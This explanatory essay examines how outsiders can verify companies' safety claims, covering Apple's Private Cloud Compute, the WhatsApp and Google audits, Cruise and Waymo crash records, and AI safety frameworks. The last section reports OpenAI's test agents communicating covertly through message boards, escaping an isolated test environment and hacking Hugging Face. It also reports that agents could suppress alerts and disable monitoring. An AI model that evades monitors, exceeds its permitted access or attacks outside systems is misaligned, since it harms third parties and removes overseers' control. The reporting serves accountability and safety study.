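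That October, fourteen computer scientists, including Ross Anderson, Ronald Rivest and Bruce Schneier, published the fullest version of the argument, *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argued that scanning on people's own devices treats everyone as a suspect and gives the authorities a way to reach data that people have not shared with anyone. Apple limited its scan to photos on their way to iCloud, but the scientists considered this limit only a policy, which a company or government could change once the software was on the phone. They also expected determined offenders to find ways around the scanning.

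### The case for scanning and Apple's withdrawal

The case for scanning is that images of child sexual abuse record crimes against real children, who suffer again when the pictures circulate, and that companies that look for these images find many. In 2020 Facebook made over 20 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and Apple made 265. Apple's customers very likely stored more of these images than its reports suggest, although the two figures are not a fair measure of effort, since many reports concern copies of the same picture and people use Facebook to share pictures.

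In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, the cryptographer Bellare called action against child sexual abuse images laudable and argued that Apple had found a way to act while respecting privacy. He had a point, because Apple would have learned less about innocent customers than it would by scanning every photo on a server, which is the usual practice. The critics' argument is stronger for photos that Apple could not otherwise see.

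Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, less than a month after announcing it, and abandoned it in December 2022. It also began offering end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which prevents Apple from scanning them on its servers. By August 2023, Apple had largely adopted its critics' position. It explained that month that scanning private photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for searches of other content.

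### Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. End-to-end encryption cannot protect these requests from the server, because the AI model has to read them. Computing on encrypted data is possible, but according to the security firm NCC Group, the best existing methods are many orders of magnitude too inefficient for AI. Another security firm, Trail of Bits, called Apple's design exceptional in *PCC* (2024) but pointed out that it still required access to unencrypted data.

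An ordinary cloud company can promise not to keep a customer's requests, but outsiders generally cannot verify the promise. One new version of the software could start recording everything by mistake. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* makes this criticism of the industry and sets out five requirements for doing better:

1. **Stateless computation.** A server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
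2. **Enforceable guarantees.** The technology itself has to enforce the privacy promises, without relying on outside components.
3. **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's staff have no way to bypass the protections, even to fix an emergency.
4. **Non-targetability.** An attacker cannot go after one chosen person's data without attacking the whole system.
5. **Verifiable transparency.** Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running the same software.

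Apple's engineers met the first requirement partly by having each server generate a new random encryption key for its disk whenever it restarts, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. To meet the third, they left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a server remotely. To prevent targeting, they route requests through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The system that assigns requests to servers has no information about who sent them, so an attacker who controlled one server could not steer a particular person's requests to it.

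### How a phone checks a server

The fifth requirement depends on attestation, a signed statement by a computer's hardware about which software it is running, and on a transparency log, a public record to which Apple can add entries but from which it cannot secretly remove any. They work together as follows:

1. Apple prepares a new version of the server software and enters its measurements, which are hashes of all the code, in the public log.
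2. When a server starts, its security chip measures the code that it loads. The chip signs a statement containing the measurements and the server's public encryption key.
3. Before sending a request, the phone obtains these statements for a small group of servers. It checks that each signature comes from hardware that Apple has certified.
4. The phone looks for the measurements in the log.
5. If they are there, the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. If a server's measurements are missing from the log, the phone does not send it the data.

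A transparency log usually prevents secret changes by combining hashes. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any old entry would change this final hash, so an outsider who saved last month's final hash can demand proof that today's log still includes everything from last month. The proofs are short, and showing that one entry is among a million takes only about 20 hashes. A dishonest operator could still show one log to a victim and another to everyone else, so people have to compare the final hashes they receive.

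Researchers can therefore take a copy of the software and confirm that its hash matches the one phones accept, which Huawei's inspectors could not do. But the phone's check only identifies the software. Somebody still has to read the code to find out whether it is safe, and Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a version after entering it in the log. During that time, people may be sending requests to software that no outsider has been able to inspect. Because of the log, Apple cannot later deny that the version existed, which gives it a good reason not to put anything scandalous in the software.

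### What researchers can inspect

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running the server software on an ordinary Mac, where researchers can examine it, modify it and send it test requests. Apple publishes the complete software in binary form and the source code of certain important parts. It pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) reported that a researcher at the security firm had used these tools to find a flaw that could have compromised the system's privacy protections. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. This is good evidence that outsiders can do useful work with what Apple gives them. It also shows the limit of attestation, because phones would have accepted a server running the flawed version as long as that version was in the log.

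Researchers cannot inspect the hardware in the same way. Apple designs the chips, certifies them and writes the phone software that checks the certificates, so a customer who doubts Apple's honesty cannot test the hardware herself. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components during manufacture and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer watches. Independent auditors also report every quarter on how Apple prepares and protects the servers. But Apple states that these auditors give no opinion on its AI services, so a clean report is little evidence about the software that handles a request.

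### WhatsApp and Google

Meta announced a similar service for WhatsApp in 2025 that would let AI summarise people's unread messages without letting Meta read them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promised that any attempt to weaken the protections would either stop the system from working or become publicly discoverable. Cloudflare, a separate internet company, keeps the log of approved software, which makes the log harder for Meta to tamper with.

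Meta hired two security firms to examine the service, and both published their findings. NCC Group spent 115 working days on its review, and its *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 problems, 16 of which Meta fixed. One of the most notable was that an attacker could have kept using an old version of the software with known flaws indefinitely. The old version was in the log, but the phone did not check whether its approval was still current.

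Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reported 28 problems, eight of them serious. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else.) In one case, the servers loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurements. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to add code that copied messages, and the attestation would still have looked correct. Meta then strictly limited what the settings could contain.

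Another problem was that attestations had nothing to show they were recent. Somebody who broke into a server once could have saved its attestation and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta now has the phone send a random number that must appear in the signed attestation, so an old one no longer works. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones.

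The two firms emphasised different faults, which is a reason to want more than one auditor. Their reports are more informative than a certificate, because readers can see what went wrong and judge whether the responses are adequate. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that users must still trust Meta to guard its signing keys, not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts whose source code is private, and not to conspire with Cloudflare or with Fastly, which runs the relay. The reviewers recommended publishing all the source code with reproducible builds, and Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on this but had not finished. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's secure hardware, so the protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machines.

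Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, originally required users to trust the company more than Apple's system did. The phone encrypted its request with a key, and Google's internal systems let a server use that key only after checking the server's software. The phone did not check the server's attestation directly. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, another NCC Group review, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) judged that this gave strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still choose to expose the data. They considered this unavoidable because whoever designs the hardware that processes unencrypted data can always build in a way to extract it.

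Google paid for that review, which did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that isolates some of the servers. In September 2026 the company published results from another outside audit and a public record of its server software. According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), phones will be able to verify the software before sending personal data, which brings the design closer to Apple's.

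The same announcement also included a plan that would weaken one of the original protections. Until then, Google's service had erased everything when a task ended. Google now plans to store what the AI learns about each user, encrypted with keys kept only on the user's own devices. This would make an assistant more useful, but an attacker who broke into the system while it was answering a request might find months of personal history instead of one question.

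### Apple's move to Google's data centres

Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips in its own data centres. In January 2026 it agreed to base its next AI models on Google's Gemini (Shrivastava, *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech*). On 8 June it announced that some requests would also go to Google's data centres, on machines with Nvidia and Intel processors and a Google security chip (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). By November, Apple's most capable cloud model was running there, and the new version of Siri had been available as a beta since September (Observer, *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers*, 2026).

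Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the five requirements have not changed and that phones will trust only software Apple has approved. The company keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak personal data if compromised, attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or careless chip maker should not be enough to defeat it.

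This is a sensible precaution, and in one respect it improves on the original design, in which Apple vouched for its own hardware. But customers now also depend on Google, Intel and Nvidia, and Google has physical possession of the machines. There is also less published evidence. As of July 2026, the latest audit period Apple listed had ended on 30 April, before the company announced the move. Apple began testing the Google servers with only some of the protections in place and planned to add the rest over the summer. It promised researchers the same depth of access as before, including live servers in a special research mode.

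## Driverless taxis: Cruise, Waymo and the safety record

Apple's customers can confirm which software a server is running, but they need experts to tell them whether it is safe. Outsiders can also judge driverless taxis by their results, because the cars use public streets and their crashes involve other people. This works well for common accidents but much less well for rare ones. In August 2023 two companies had permission to carry paying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars at any hour: Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Cruise lost its permits that October, after a crash that it had not fully described to regulators.

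### The San Francisco collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the taxi could not have avoided hitting her. It stopped, but its software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. The taxi drove forward about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

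Cruise staff met officials the next day, when senior employees already knew about the dragging. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included it. Electrek (2024) reports that part of the video did not reach regulators, which the law firm Quinn Emanuel attributed to internet problems. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the law firm's finding that Cruise "did not verbally point out these facts" to the regulators, who had missed them. The company also showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging.

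California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the department everything. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service in other cities.

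Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents, according to Rogerson (2024), in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Its report, released in January 2024, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) said the firm had found that nobody intentionally deceived regulators. The firm had written only that the evidence reviewed so far "does not establish" that anyone meant to mislead them. Luu, who read five news stories and skimmed the report, thought four of the stories were probably written by people who had not read it. The law firm was also not disinterested. Smith (2024) pointed out that its clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report said nothing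 about GM's internal discussions.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, and the government deferred prosecution in return. Cruise had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, for incomplete crash reports, and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission.

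### Why Cruise's service ended

The car's fault was dangerous but fairly easy to fix. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision. Cruise's incomplete disclosure was harder to put right, because regulators depend on a company's account of crashes they did not see. Cruise had left out the worst part of this crash, so regulators had reason to doubt its other reports. The chief executive resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed nine other managers in December.

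But Cruise had safety problems besides the crash. In August, the DMV had told it to halve its San Francisco fleet after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had crashed much more often per mile in San Francisco than human Uber drivers, while Waymo's had crashed less often. The DMV might eventually have acted against Cruise even if everyone had seen the full video.

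GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. Cruise had by then resumed testing with people behind the wheel, so a return was still possible. The disclosure failure was probably the main reason the taxis came off the road in 2023, but they probably stayed off mainly because of the cost of starting again. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial by comparison.

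### Waymo's published record

Waymo regularly publishes updated crash figures. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its crashes on ordinary streets, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives its figures for the main types of crash in which someone reported an injury.

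| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a vehicle alongside | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Across all crash types, including those not listed, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 85%, which allows for chance in Waymo's count but treats the human rate as exact. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The interval for that figure is wider, about 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

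The most recent peer-reviewed version that Waymo cites is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and was written mostly by the company's own researchers. It found 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than the human benchmarks, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and 85% fewer serious crashes, though with a wider interval of 39% to 99%. The later data make the case for fewer serious crashes much stronger.

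The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Until 2025, federal rules made driverless car companies report minor bumps that human drivers would not report, so the researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure.

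The IIHS results varied by city. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers. Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

### Which figures outsiders can check

Waymo must report its crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes identifiers that let anyone match its totals to the federal files. Hiding an injury crash would be difficult because the injured person, the police or an insurer may also have a record of it. The figures for human drivers come from state crash and mileage records. Waymo supplies its own mileage, but it would have to exaggerate the total more than fivefold to make a crash rate equal to that of human drivers look 82% lower. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies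 because they do not publish their mileage.

The company also writes the descriptions of its crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to classify thousands of these descriptions from driverless car companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way from the descriptions. This is a small sample from one unpublished paper, but the mismatch is a good reason to prefer measurable outcomes, such as whether an airbag went off.

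Waymo relies on police reports to decide which crashes caused serious injuries, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Only three crashes are confirmed as serious, so if three of the unknown ones also turned out to be serious, the rate would double, though the reduction would still be about 90%.

### Is it a fair comparison?

Critics object that average human drivers are too low a standard, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, said in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that self-driving cars should be held to a higher one. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers travel. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo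 had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims over about 25 million miles than people driving recent-model cars.

That reply is strong on current road safety. Careful drivers would have to be much safer than average to outperform Waymo, given its 82% reduction against all drivers. Still, a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober professional driver should expect an improvement smaller than 82%.

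Another objection is that Waymo chooses easier roads. The company largely accounts for differences between neighbourhoods by giving more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, and its main cities get little snow. It also leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has not driven enough miles on them. Waymo also raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74%.

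Many of the taxis are also empty between trips, with no driver or passenger to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Empty cars explained about 42% of that gap. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to account for most of its advantage.

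Finally, the cars can request help from staff at a remote centre when a situation is confusing. Waymo says outside auditors found that its practice meets industry standards. Remote help hardly matters when judging crash rates, because a passenger gets the car and the support staff together. It matters more when many cars need help at once, and injury rates give little warning of the failures that can result. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets while requests for assistance piled up.

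### School buses, floods and closed freeways

Waymo recalled its cars several times in a year for faults that had caused few or no injuries. For most of the recalls, it changed the software or restricted where the cars could go.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | about 3,000 |
| May 2026 | Entering flooded roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
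| November 2026 (two recalls) | Entering closed freeway lanes; failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

The repairs did not always work. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the school bus recall because most of the incidents had happened after the date of the repair, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency is also investigating a collision between a Waymo taxi and a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. In Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, Waymo says that the child ran out from behind a parked car, that the taxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Investigators will need the car's data to test that comparison.

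Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, suspended them the following May after its cars had entered construction zones, and resumed them later that year. On 5 November 2026, three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department stressed that the new incidents followed corrective actions taken after those in May.

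Waymo's recall documents list 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury. The company's remedy for now is to keep its cars off freeways nationwide.

This is all consistent with the crash figures. A car that drives past a row of construction workers without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count, but it would be foolish to wait for an injury before acting. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) even found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, based on its own analysis of federal data.

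The DMV's response to Waymo was much narrower than its response to Cruise, since Waymo could keep driving on ordinary streets. Waymo had told regulators about its construction zone problem in the spring, which may have helped. But nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, so the two cases are too different to show how much Waymo's openness helped.

### The rule of three

Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge from a driving record because they are so rare, even with human drivers. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a record with no failures proves. Suppose that each mile has the same small chance *p* of a death, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

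(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* were high, a clean record would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, then, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

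Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need

3.00 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. The human rate has also changed since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the first requirement to 224 million miles.

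Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the RAND figure, but that figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. The RAND calculation counts all deaths, whoever caused them. Two deaths instead of none would raise the 3 in the formula to about 6.3 and the requirement to 578 million miles. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it's a poor benchmark for city taxis.

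Waymo accepts that its cars have not driven far enough to assess deaths separately. Its low rate of serious injuries makes a low death rate likely, since the same kinds of crash cause both, but this is an inference.

### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that every trial is alike, and a software update can break that assumption. Suppose a company drives 250 million miles without a death and then replaces its software. If the new version differs enough that the old miles no longer count, another 20 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate in the RAND estimate. In practice an update changes only part of the system, so the old record still has some value, but nobody can tell from the mileage how much.

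Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions of its system, and defends this by saying that safety researchers commonly do the same with features such as automatic braking. It says it tests each new version before release and sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. This is the right approach, but outsiders can check the crash record much more easily than the tests behind a particular update.

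New conditions cause the same difficulty. Millions of miles on dry city streets reveal little about how a car will behave in a flood or a freeway construction zone.

The rule fails when someone deliberately looks for failures. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Before anyone thought of this, the cars could have driven any number of miles without it happening, and the rule would have given a tiny upper bound on the failure rate. Once people knew the trick, they could cause the failure at will. The same is true of the rare bad inputs in Yudkowsky's example.

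Testers can use the same approach to find faults before the public is exposed to them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, a free driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had only six of the 14 driving abilities they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The researchers also found dangerous situations they had not known about. Outside testers could examine a new version of a company's software in this way before it is used on public roads, though a pass would cover only the situations they had thought to include.

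### Willingness to ride

National polls are a weak guide to whether people will use driverless taxis where they are available. In a 2022 report by the Pew Research Center, 63% of Americans said they would not want to ride in a driverless car. The motoring organisation AAA found in 2025 that 61% of American drivers were afraid to ride in one and 13% would trust it. Yet by November 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County alone.

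Support for driverless cars in San Francisco, where the taxis operate, rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in 2025, according to GrowSF, a local political group. Some supporters had probably ridden in one, while others had just got used to seeing them. Cruise, which had caused much of the earlier anger, had also stopped running taxis there.

People who already trust driverless cars are more likely to try one, so comparing riders with non-riders does not show whether riding increases trust. A better method is to question the same people before and after a ride, as Zhigang Xu and colleagues did with 300 students in China in 2018. The students trusted automated cars more afterwards, but their test rides were short, supervised and uneventful.

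A frightening ride can presumably reduce a passenger's trust. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo taxi that sped through a freeway construction zone while police chased it. Slade told CBS he had thought they were going to die. Waymo gave him three free rides, but he was not sure he would use them, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

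## AI companies' safeguards and the failures of 2026

When a driverless taxi crashes, somebody outside the company usually sees it, but AI companies test their most capable models on their own computers, so the public learns of most failures only if the company notices and decides to report them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

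### What the companies claim

AI developers make many of their safety claims in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out which abilities the company considers dangerous, such as hacking, and which safeguards it will add when a model reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A system card is a report that a company publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what safeguards it put in place. Outsiders can check some of these claims much better than others.

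| Safeguard | Typical claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company will add safeguards, or hold a model back, if it finds certain abilities | The wording, and any changes to it |
| Tests before release | The model behaved well or scored below a danger level | Some results, by repeating the tests on the released model |
| Misuse filters | They block requests for help with weapons or hacking | Whether particular requests get through |
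| Isolation of test systems | A model under test cannot reach the internet or other systems | Almost nothing |
| Monitoring | The company will notice if a model misbehaves internally | Almost nothing |

Misuse filters are the easiest safeguards to check, because anyone with an account can send a request and see whether it is blocked. Hugging Face tested some by accident while investigating the July attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the evidence with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the developer's filters. The commercial models' filters had some effect, but they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. A few blocked requests are also little evidence of how often a determined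 attacker gets through.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Outside assessments of whether the companies followed these frameworks were still limited. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises.

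### Rules that companies can rewrite

Anthropic's original policy contained "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would pause unless specified safeguards were in place. In February 2026 it published a new version that dropped the commitment to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding such a capability could have forced Anthropic into a very costly slowdown while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

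These are sensible reasons for changing the policy, and Anthropic changed it openly, but they are also reasons to give the old promise less weight. A company that can withdraw a promise before it becomes hard to keep risks much less than O'Neill's sock shop. Karnofsky's account also implies that outsiders should have been wary of any finding that a model was below the threshold, because the people who made the finding worked for the company that would otherwise have to pause.

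OpenAI kept its rule but disputed what the rule required. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Gallagher points out that OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

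OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. The AI safety commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body could settle the matter before the release. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it leaves a serious gap, because a safeguard will not reliably take effect if nobody can reliably measure the ability that triggers it.

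Outsiders can check a company's safeguards more easily when the company commits to a number. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI justified the release by saying the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Readers could judge that excuse because they knew both the limit and the score.

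### How OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the attack and wrote that its tests "run in a highly isolated environment", with network access limited to installing software packages through an internal service (OpenAI, 2026). That access was the weak point. The statement described the design accurately, but readers could not tell from it how well the limit would work.

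The test, ExploitGym, measures whether AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer, such as running programs) can find and exploit security flaws in software. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. This is a reasonable way to measure a dangerous ability, but it left the company relying on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm.

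Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. The agents were supposed to work separately. Instead they used the internal service to leave messages for one another and exploited unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, using login details that people had left exposed online and further flaws in its software. The main events, according to OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts, were these:

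| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to ExploitGym agents using a message board, but the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashes the internal service, and staff find that somebody has taken administrator-level control of it |
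| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing whose AI carried it out |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
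| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI therefore had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), acknowledges that a team saw warning signs in May and that the company should have responded earlier. It also says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The summary's timeline leaves out the alert of 27 June. OpenAI's longer technical report states that responders had already traced that alert to agents using a message board.

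The companies' accounts also leave some room for argument about who noticed the attack. In its first announcement, OpenAI said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that by OpenAI's own account it learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. The technical report supports a version between these two. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, and concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until the next day, when its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

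OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the company had used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

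The company now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. These safeguards are better than the ones in place in July, but for now they are known only from the company's statements. They may also be hard to maintain. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's attorney general noted that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

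### Six days inside OpenAI

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had answered few of the safety community's questions. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had posted a list of 13 points to explore. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let him investigate with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

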